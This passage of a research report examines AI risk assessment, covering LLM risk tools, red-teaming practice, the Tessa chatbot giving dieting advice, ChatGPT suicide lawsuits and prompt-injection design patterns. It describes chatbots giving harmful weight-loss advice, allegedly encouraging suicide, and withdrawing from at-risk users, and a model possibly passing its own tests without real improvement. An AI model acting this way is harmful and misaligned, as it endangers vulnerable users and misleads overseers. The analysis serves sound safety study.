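This is stronger evidence than Farsight's harm counts, because outside experts judged the work and both groups followed the same steps. The LLM raised the plans' average rating from slightly inadequate to slightly adequate. The plans were still weaker than the descriptions of the risks, and nobody put them into practice.

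The builders rated the two versions about equally useful, although the experts saw a clear difference in the results. A builder's satisfaction with such a tool is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the analysis. Some participants worried about relying too much on the LLM, and one expected less experienced colleagues to accept whatever it suggested.

In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) tried to improve the weak incident matching. Their tool compares products and incidents by the wording of their descriptions and by features such as the type of technology, field of use and intended users. For an email marketing product, matching on wording alone found a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a user. RiskLens found one in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails.

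GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's choice in 212 of 246 such comparisons, or 86.2%. The same model had supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking, so the evaluation was not fully independent. As a check, one author judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

RiskLens also writes a scenario for the new product and suggests mitigations. In one study, 21 students and researchers rated their own risk assessment plans higher on all 11 measures after using the tool. The study had no control group and no outside rating of the plans, and the Privy trial is a reason to give such self-ratings little weight.

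The participants' criticisms were more useful. One pointed out that an incident involving missing consent may not apply to a company that already obtains informed consent. Tang and colleagues then added 13 features to the comparison, including existing safeguards and vulnerable groups. They acknowledge that recording a safeguard does not fully show whether it would stop a particular failure. STPA's last two steps address that question.

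A simpler option is a list of questions. In *yellow teaming*, unlike red teaming, a team considers what would follow if very many people used its product as intended. *Build Responsible AI Products with your own Yellow Teaming LLM* describes the practice on the blog of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The team considers consequences for users, the company and society, and then what would follow from each. Suggested questions include what behaviour a feature will encourage, what new things people will be able to do, and which groups might be left behind.

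PyTorch's post on yellow teaming also provides a system prompt that makes an LLM raise one consequence at a time, each with a question about how to improve the design. In the post's example, an app turns group chats into pop songs and earns money from advertising, and the conversation moves from the app's direct effects to the spread of misinformation. The post presents yellow teaming as good for business as well as for users, but reports no evaluation of its effects.

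### Who acts on the list

People who volunteer to test these tools may already care about responsible AI. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, point out this problem in earlier studies and focus on practitioners who are not already committed. They observed meetings at one organisation that had templates, training and a governance team. Project teams largely ignored the templates. One data scientist skipped the fairness section, and another team filled in its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

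The researchers then had an LLM write short stories about severe and surprising harms from a practitioner's own kind of product. In one, maintenance software learns to postpone repairs to a lift because only one disabled employee uses it. In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms, and found five times as many new categories of harm, as those who read ordinary generated stories. Surprising stories hold people's attention, but they may distract from mundane failures such as the omitted doses that hospital teams left off their lists.

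Even a motivated team needs an organisation that will act on its findings. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Eleven described testing that started only after developers had built the software, when changes are expensive. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. Its leaders ordered the attacks to stop, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

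Testers often looked for a narrow range of problems. An expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat them. A reply that encourages self-harm in ordinary words could pass such a test. Testers rarely drew on research with users, and they gave vague answers when the interviewer asked whom they were protecting. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gaps from interviews with 22 people who create or evaluate collections of test prompts. The interviewees' ideas of risk led them to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user.

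Red teams also tended to have little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team was four part-time interns. Some findings did reach product teams, and two participants described passing on problems with suggested fixes. Resistance grew when a finding called for a redesign. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams from early in design, while the product is still easy to change.

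These accounts come from a small group in one country and mostly give the testers' side, so they cannot show how common such pressure is. But participants in the Privy trial, who worked in the United States and Britain, had similar concerns. One told Lee and colleagues that leadership would decide whether to act on a privacy risk or release the feature anyway. Another said that if developers used the tool, none of the reports would reach leadership, because they would not want to get into trouble for what they had missed.

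## Tessa: an eating-disorder helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Its developers read tens of thousands of users' messages and rewrote the replies that worried them. But in May 2023, Tessa gave dieting advice on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. By then, the company running the service had added a feature that could generate new answers.

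### The scripted design

Tessa grew out of Student Bodies, an online prevention course in which human moderators encouraged participants. Moderators improved the results but cost too much for a large audience, so university researchers tried to automate part of their work. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes the new course, which had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as critical comments, healthy eating and exercise. The researchers wrote the replies in advance, and a company called X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the software.

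The software also used AI to judge whether a message was positive, negative or unsure, and chose among the prepared replies accordingly. This version could therefore choose the wrong reply but could not write a new one. Because it used AI in this way, *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* (Sharp, Torous and West, 2023) disputes the description of Tessa as rule-based, and Tessa's developers call it a hybrid.

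### What the developers had not expected

The developers expected users to type an answer to each question and expected praise to encourage them to continue. To see what happened in practice, seven reviewers read transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users.

Tessa's praise turned out to be risky. One user wrote that they had felt best about their body when underweight, and Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that they could recall feeling confident. Another said their healthy eating goal was not to eat, and Tessa congratulated them. The team changed the second reply to thank users for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording still did not address the plan to stop eating.

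Tessa also raised false alarms. When a user wrote that negative talk about bodies was "hurting myself", the software started its crisis module and asked about suicidal thoughts. The user said no, but the conversation looped until they gave up. The team kept the crisis module because it might catch a real emergency, but switched off other trigger words unrelated to the course.

By 10 March 2020, the team had made many such changes. In the 26,305 lines of comments from then on, about half of the total, the reviewers found only a few minor errors. But they relied on their own judgement of what counted as a problem, did not measure how often they agreed, and had no data showing that the changes helped users. Changes to the software could also cause new faults. For example, after the team added a reminder message, some users could not unsubscribe. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend regular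 review even after a program is "finalized".

### What the trial measured

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot or join a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more in the chatbot group, but the difference was small (d = 0.19). The chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women accepted thinness as an ideal. It reduced overall symptoms of eating disorders at three months but not at six.

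Most importantly, the odds of staying free of an eating disorder were about twice as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group. A waiting list is easy to beat, though, because those women received nothing to use. Sharp, Torous and West recommend comparing such chatbots with one that talks about something else.

The trial is decent evidence that the scripted course helps women at risk of an eating disorder. The developers had screened out people who already seemed to have one, so the trial provides no evidence about them.

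### The upgrade and the first complaints

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, and Cass ran it free of charge. NEDA intended it for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for people who already had one, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Later in 2022, Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa. Its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called this an "enhanced question and answer feature" and part of a systems upgrade. Visitors in 2023 were therefore using a different version from the one in the trial.

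Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. In October 2022, NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity. Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, a distinction that she said encourages a diet mentality. Cass quickly removed the text. Rauws said it came from the scripts and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead Tessa's development, denied that her team had written it.

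Rauws described a second incident, in early 2023, in which the generative feature gave an answer outside NEDA's guidelines. He said NEDA had reported it and Cass had dealt with it immediately. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she did not know which incident he meant.

In March 2023, Thompson told volunteers that NEDA would close its helpline and begin to "pivot" to automated help from Tessa. She later said these were separate decisions and Tessa was not a replacement. News of the closure led Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, to try the chatbot in late May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit, and recommended that she weigh herself regularly. Maxwell published her experience, and NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May. A psychologist who tested the chatbot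 received the same weight-loss target.

### Who knew about the change?

NEDA's explanation changed. Thompson first told VentureBeat that "bad actors" had been trying to trick Tessa during a 600% surge in traffic. In a statement to Cheddar News, NEDA said that someone had hacked the chatbot and that its arrangement with Cass did not allow for generative programming. By June, NEDA was saying that Cass had added generative AI without telling it. Rauws replied that the contract covered the change. The public accounts do not show whether NEDA or Rauws is right.

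Fitzsimmons-Craft said Tessa, as originally designed, could not go off its script. She was no longer involved in developing it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). If NEDA's account is right, neither the charity nor the researchers who knew the scripts best had a chance to check the new feature.

The claim that Tessa was attacked is unconvincing. Cass said that visitors had asked many questions about weight loss and healthy eating, but people worried about their weight ask those questions anyway. NEDA also said, citing a count from Cass, that only about 25 of 25,000 messages that weekend were harmful, but the total includes messages on every subject. The share of weight-loss questions that received a harmful answer would be more informative, but nobody has published it.

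### The same advice for different people

The first Wall Street Journal report noted that advice like Tessa's could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health but is wrong for someone with anorexia. For this reason, two of Cass's safeguards did not help. Rauws said that the feature used only authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers, in this case a suggestion to consult a healthcare provider. But weight-loss advice from an authoritative source can still be dangerous for a reader with anorexia, and adding a disclaimer leaves the advice in the answer.

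In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the user's circumstances matter. In their example, someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the reply suggests the same weekly weight loss as Tessa did. That advice may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family, but not an isolated 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

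The researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. They also asked people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each client's profile had 14 details, and the most vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as chronic illness, debt and isolation.

The evaluators were not people. OpenAI's o3 model rated each reply for a generic user, and then rated the same reply again with a client's profile in view. The scale ran from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Kempermann and colleagues report these average scores:

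| Advice and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

For the most vulnerable clients, the scores fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". A team that tests its product without considering particular users would see only the scores in the first column.

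The exact size of the drop is uncertain because no human experts checked o3's ratings. A model that has just read about a client's problems may also mark a reply down more than an experienced clinician would. It is more believable that there was a drop, since the ratings fell for all three models and both subjects.

Users might solve part of the problem by describing themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five personal details to each question and collected new replies. For highly vulnerable clients, the average score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. The details came either from a list that professionals considered relevant or from a list that users said they would be likely to share. The choice of list made no significant difference, because the two were nearly the same.

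### When users do not mention an eating disorder

People with eating disorders may not see themselves as ill, so they may not mention the illness when they ask for advice. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), including Fitzsimmons-Craft, studied this problem in *Safer for Whom?* using 97 real questions from an online eating-disorder forum. Three newer models (GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6) answered each question with and without a short invented biography of the user.

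Biographies that mentioned an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100. High-risk replies were about twice as common without a biography as with one, even though many questions contained hints such as slang from eating-disorder communities.

The models also gave safer replies to users with a low body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) than to those with a high BMI. The gap was about 15 points for two of the models and 25 for Qwen3.6. Some extra caution makes sense when an underweight person wants to lose weight, but people with a high BMI can have eating disorders too. The models gave slightly safer replies to women than to men, and to white users than to Black or Asian users.

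Another AI model graded these replies. On a sample, its ratings matched a clinician's 74% of the time. Its errors more often made a reply look too safe than too risky, so the scores may understate the risk.

Language models can give unsafe answers even to ordinary questions. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), a clinician rated 268 replies from three small, older models. When the question gave no sign of an eating disorder and asked for nothing extreme, she judged 4% of the advice from one model unsafe, and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages come from only about 23 replies per model, and the clinician was one of the researchers.

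### Which controls have been tested?

Chatbots with fixed scripts have the most evidence behind them. Besides Tessa's trial, *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ED ESSI, a scripted chatbot for people waiting for eating-disorder treatment. ED ESSI reduced symptoms, according to *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026). JEM, another scripted chatbot, handled more than 8,000 public sessions in its first six months in Australia and Canada, and no user reported an adverse event. This is weak evidence of safety, because the users were anonymous and the researchers could not follow them up. NEDA had also pointed to 5,200 Tessa users without a complaint.

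Scripts let experts read every reply before release, but the replies can still be bad, as the praise for not eating shows. Scripts can also leave people without an answer. Tessa did not respond when a Gizmodo reporter typed "I hate my body". JEM handles unexpected messages better. It replies that it does not understand and gives contacts for crisis services.

Nobody has tested how well a review after each change prevents harm, but Tessa's developers recorded the time that reviewing took. Over six months, it took at most 60 hours of reading transcripts and eight one-hour meetings. Reading transcripts reveals a bad reply only after a user has received it, so a team should also test the new version before release with risky questions, such as "How can I lose weight?" for an eating-disorder charity. Both checks depend on someone telling the reviewers that the software has changed, and a contract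 could require that notice.

Knowing who the users are only partly helps. The questionnaire that Tessa's developers used to screen out people with eating disorders detects about 90% of anorexia cases but only 55% of purging disorder cases. Maxwell could reach the chatbot on NEDA's website although it was not meant for people with her history.

A charity like NEDA could avoid the need to identify vulnerable users by giving nobody weight-loss advice. Its policy already ruled out such advice, but the upgraded chatbot gave it anyway. In the study by Pucci and colleagues, the clinician judged every full refusal safe, though the specialists the researchers consulted also wanted replies to show empathy. This approach would be harder to apply to a general health assistant, because Wang and colleagues warn that refusing all questions about food and exercise denies people useful help and can treat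 ordinary concerns as signs of illness.

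## ChatGPT and users at risk of suicide or self-harm

A charity can forbid its chatbot to give one kind of dangerous advice, as NEDA's policy did with weight loss. This is harder for OpenAI to do with ChatGPT, because people use it for homework, recipes and companionship, and some bring up suicide during conversations about something else. In its 2022 analysis of Codex, OpenAI had already cited encouraging suicide as an example of direct harm. In October 2025, two months after the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his death, OpenAI described how it was changing ChatGPT's replies to people in distress.

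### From written descriptions to controls

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a process with five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the types of harm that could occur.
2. Measure it with tests, data from real conversations and research with users.
3. Ask outside experts in mental health and safety to review the definitions and policies.
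4. Reduce the risk by training the model further and changing the product.
5. Measure again, and make more changes where needed.

The first step covers the same topics as a what-if session, but its output is more detailed than a log sheet. OpenAI writes guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad replies to them. The taxonomy for emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy use of ChatGPT from signs that someone has become attached to it at the expense of their relationships, obligations or wellbeing. The October update also covered suicide and self-harm, and psychosis and mania.

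More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. Some wrote ideal replies to sample messages, and others rated replies from different models. OpenAI trained the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. In one published example, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to what people offer, not replace them, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. OpenAI also uses the taxonomies to track the model's performance before and after release.

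Several controls work outside the model. The software moves sensitive conversations that start with other models to a safer one. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take a break during long sessions. Unlike the debt charity's assistant, none of these controls passes the conversation to a member of staff, so reaching a person depends on the user making a call.

### What the October figures measure

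OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so this would be 1.2 million people. Its estimate for messages, 0.05%, is based on a broader definition that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis and mania | Emotional reliance |
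|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Compliance on hard test conversations, August version of GPT-5 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Compliance on the same test, October version | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Estimated reduction in non-compliant replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

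The compliance scores come from automated grading of more than 1,000 conversations in each area. OpenAI chose conversations that its models tend to handle badly, so a score of 91% means that 91% of the replies to these difficult cases matched the behaviour OpenAI wants, not that 9% of suicidal users get a bad reply.

For the 52% figure, clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model central to many of the lawsuits, on 630 replies about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so the reduction could mean a drop from 60 bad replies per hundred to 29, or from 20 to fewer than 10.

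The clinicians often disagreed with each other. Any two reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. A clinician might therefore reject many replies that the automated test passes.

The results for psychosis and mania also raise doubts about the automated scores. Non-compliant replies fell from 73% to 8% on the automated test, a reduction of about 89%, but the clinicians saw a reduction of only 39%. GPT-4o may have handled these conversations better than the August version of GPT-5 did. Or the model may have learned to satisfy the taxonomies, which define a pass on the test, without improving as much in clinicians' judgment. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

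They also all come from OpenAI, which wrote the definitions, chose the conversations and trained the model to meet its own standard. OpenAI calls the clinicians independent, but they belong to a network it created. Outside testing has been less reassuring. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) cites adversarial research in which protections could lapse when the framing of a conversation changed.

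OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from a different set of hard tests, graded by language models. These tests check only whether a reply breaks OpenAI's rules. On messages about self-harm intent, the share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% in August to 93.3% in October. On instructions for self-harm, it rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, so about one reply in nine was still unacceptable. A few unrelated scores fell slightly, such as accuracy on short factual questions, from 46% to 44%. Tessa's developers also found that a change made for one purpose could cause faults elsewhere. Rerunning the whole set of tests is a way to catch such faults.

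Long conversations need their own tests. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. It then built a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios likely to cause failures, and estimated in October that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on them.

### Why a detector for a rare event raises many false alarms

Some of these controls, including the move to a safer model, work only if the software detects that a conversation is risky. Suppose a detector scans a million messages, and 500 of them (0.05%) show signs of suicidal thoughts. The table compares two hypothetical settings for the detector.

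| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risky messages it flags | 90% | 60% |
| Share of other messages it wrongly flags | 1% | 0.1% |
| Risky messages flagged | 450 | 300 |
| Risky messages missed | 50 | 200 |
| False alarms | 9,995 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 4% | 23% |

The sensitive setting wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages, but there are 999,500 of those, so false alarms outnumber real ones 22 to 1. The strict setting raises far fewer false alarms but misses four times as many people in danger. A detector's recall is the share of risky messages it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to get useful recall, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

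The response to an alarm should therefore depend on how much harm a false alarm does. Showing a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it is a small nuisance. Suspending their accounts or sending the police to their homes would be far worse, so a team would need a much more precise detector, or a person to check each alarm, before doing either.

False alarms also affect estimates of how common the problem is. Someone who counted the alarms in the sensitive setting would conclude that about 1% of messages were risky, roughly 20 times the true share. The 0.15% is best read as a rough estimate, because OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its figures considerably and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

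### Risk that emerges over time

A detector that reads one message at a time will also miss danger that is clear only in context. Suppose a user writes on Monday that they see no way forward, and on Friday asks for help finding a new home for their dog. The second message looks like an ordinary request unless it is read together with the first.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two controls for such cases. The first works within a conversation. OpenAI updated its policies and training so that the model takes earlier warning signs into account when it answers a later request. It can then refuse the dangerous part of that request, try to calm the situation or guide the user towards support.

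The second control works across separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a safety summary, a short factual note about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT keeps the summary for a limited time and uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health professionals advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and for how long. OpenAI says these summaries are separate from the general memory that personalises replies.

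OpenAI tested both controls on difficult simulated conversations:

| Improvement in safe replies | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

Again, these improvements are reported without starting rates. If 50% is a relative gain, safe replies could have risen from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. Gains this large still suggest that the earlier model often missed what was clear from the context.

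In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors matter because they can affect later conversations. A summary that attributes a fictional character's plans to the novelist could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious, while one that plays down a real threat could leave it not cautious enough. The announcement does not state whether users can read or correct their summaries.

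The notes also contain some of the most sensitive information a person can reveal. In the trail assistant's analysis, connecting social media accounts to control one hazard would have made a privacy hazard worse, and safety summaries involve a similar trade-off. OpenAI protects this information mainly by keeping the summaries narrow and temporary.

### When caution does harm

OpenAI also checked whether safety summaries made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This check is useful, but it does not measure whether the summaries harm users in distress, who may need the conversation to continue.

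Judd and colleagues had 43 clinicians and trainees in the United States play five invented clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide in random order, one per message, including hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression and an earlier suicide attempt. After each reply, the participant recorded whether it named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific contact such as a crisis line, and invited the client to keep talking.

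Across 829 replies, the model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It gave a specific contact in 41% of replies and invited the client to continue the conversation in only 14%. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a client who mentioned past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation had fallen to 0.8% by the seventh message, about a sixth of its starting value.

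Judd and colleagues call the chatbot's withdrawal in such replies a hazard, though a developer might regard the replies as safe because they are kind and contain nothing dangerous. The researchers cite evidence that asking about suicide in a clinical setting does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. People who confide in a chatbot because they fear being judged may feel rejected when it stops engaging, which could discourage them from seeking help elsewhere.

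The study used invented clients, so it does not show how real users react. Each message added a risk factor, so the results cannot separate the effect of disclosing more risk from the effect of a longer conversation. ChatGPT may also behave differently from OLMo. In one of OpenAI's published examples, the reply to a user with frightening delusions includes a crisis number, followed by a suggestion to keep talking and a question about what frightens the user most. But OpenAI's October and May figures do not show how often ChatGPT keeps engaging with someone at risk.

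A team testing its own product could count a cold or abrupt ending as a failure, alongside harmful advice. The five items the clinicians recorded would be a reasonable first checklist.

### What the lawsuits allege and how OpenAI responds

Adam Raine, 16, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Courthouse News reported their allegation that ChatGPT went from helping with homework to acting as his "suicide coach". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI has technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

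OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also argued that its liability was limited and that he had misused the product.

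Blocking every conversation about self-harm would have the same flaw as the debt charity's filter, which leaves a person in danger with an error notice. The 100 referrals don't show that the control behind them helped. In a what-if session, a team could ask what should happen after the product has referred the same person to help ten times.

Many more suits followed. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told a judge that the number of cases over suicide and other harm could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

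Eight US states also sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states also allege that OpenAI's models flatter users and imitate emotion to keep them engaged. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. In November, Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported allegations that Google's Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

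### Rulings and settlements

The rulings have mostly decided whether and where cases can proceed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Coordination lets one court handle their shared issues before trial without deciding who is right. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge did not think the related state case would resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

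An earlier ruling in a case against another company, Character.AI, went further. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots, died. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, as Daily Journal reported. She also allowed Garcia to treat the chatbot as a product, and makers can be liable for defective products.

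In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had backed the company, agreed to settle Garcia's case before it reached a verdict, along with several similar cases. They did not publish the terms. The coordinated cases against OpenAI continue. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

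### Was the harm foreseeable?

The plaintiffs say OpenAI knew of the danger. In the Canadian case, Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It alleges that the chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff because he feared falling behind competitors. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states similarly cite whistleblowers and allege that OpenAI released one model after another without enough testing.

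OpenAI's clearest argument about foreseeability is in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions, because a company can foresee that some users will be suicidal without knowing which ones. OpenAI's own documents make it hard to argue that the company was unaware of the general risk. The Codex analysis named it in 2022, and the October 2025 announcement calls OpenAI's safety measures for suicide and self-harm "longstanding". This evidence also weakens the argument about misuse, because in California misuse usually defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it.

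The evidence is less clear on how the harm came about. Many of the suits describe a user who grew dependent on ChatGPT over weeks or months. OpenAI did not announce until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, and it described controls for risk across separate conversations in May 2026. The public documents do not show whether the company had failed to anticipate this route to harm or had not treated it as urgent. Internal records that emerge in court may show which.

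One of the October 2026 cases would be hard for any detector to catch. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had no history of mental illness, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations and convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If this account is accurate, many of the warning signs would have looked like a bright teenager's interest in philosophy. A team that defined the problem only as users expressing distress would have missed the case, because the alleged danger came from the chatbot's own replies.

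### What California's companion-chatbot law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that a business uses only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, so it would probably not cover the debt charity's assistant.

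As enacted, the law requires the operator of a companion chatbot to:

- have a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express them to a crisis service, and publish its details online;
- tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person could think it was human;
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
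- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content for them;
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027, on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it made.

A person whom a violation injures can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

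The law requires crisis referrals but sets no standard for how well the detector must work. An operator could report many referrals because many users are in danger or because its detector raises many false alarms. Operators must also report their protocols for prohibiting the chatbot from responding about suicidal thoughts. A cautious operator could meet that requirement by ending such conversations early, which is the behaviour that worried the clinicians. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it does not require operators to find out what happened to users after a referral.

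## Designing a résumé screener and two medical chatbots against prompt injection

Unlike Tessa's dieting advice, prompt injection involves an attacker, so a team has to ask who that could be as well as what could go wrong. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) wrote a threat model for each of ten example products, setting out who might attack, what the attacker can control and what the attacker wants. They then compared a naive design with safer ones and noted how much less useful each safer design would be.

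The safer designs follow the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger an action that harms the product or anything around it. For example, the debt charity's assistant could still read the fraudulent lender's letter, but the letter could not make it send an email or open another client's file. The principle also covers what the agent writes, because a reply can leak private data or mislead another agent that reads it.

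### Why the limits go around the model

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, or tell it to do so in the system prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think such defences help but don't guarantee protection. They point to image recognition, where more than a decade of research has not stopped small changes to a picture from fooling models. A filter on the input is often a model too, so the attacker has to fool two models instead of one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and they limit the damage that follows.

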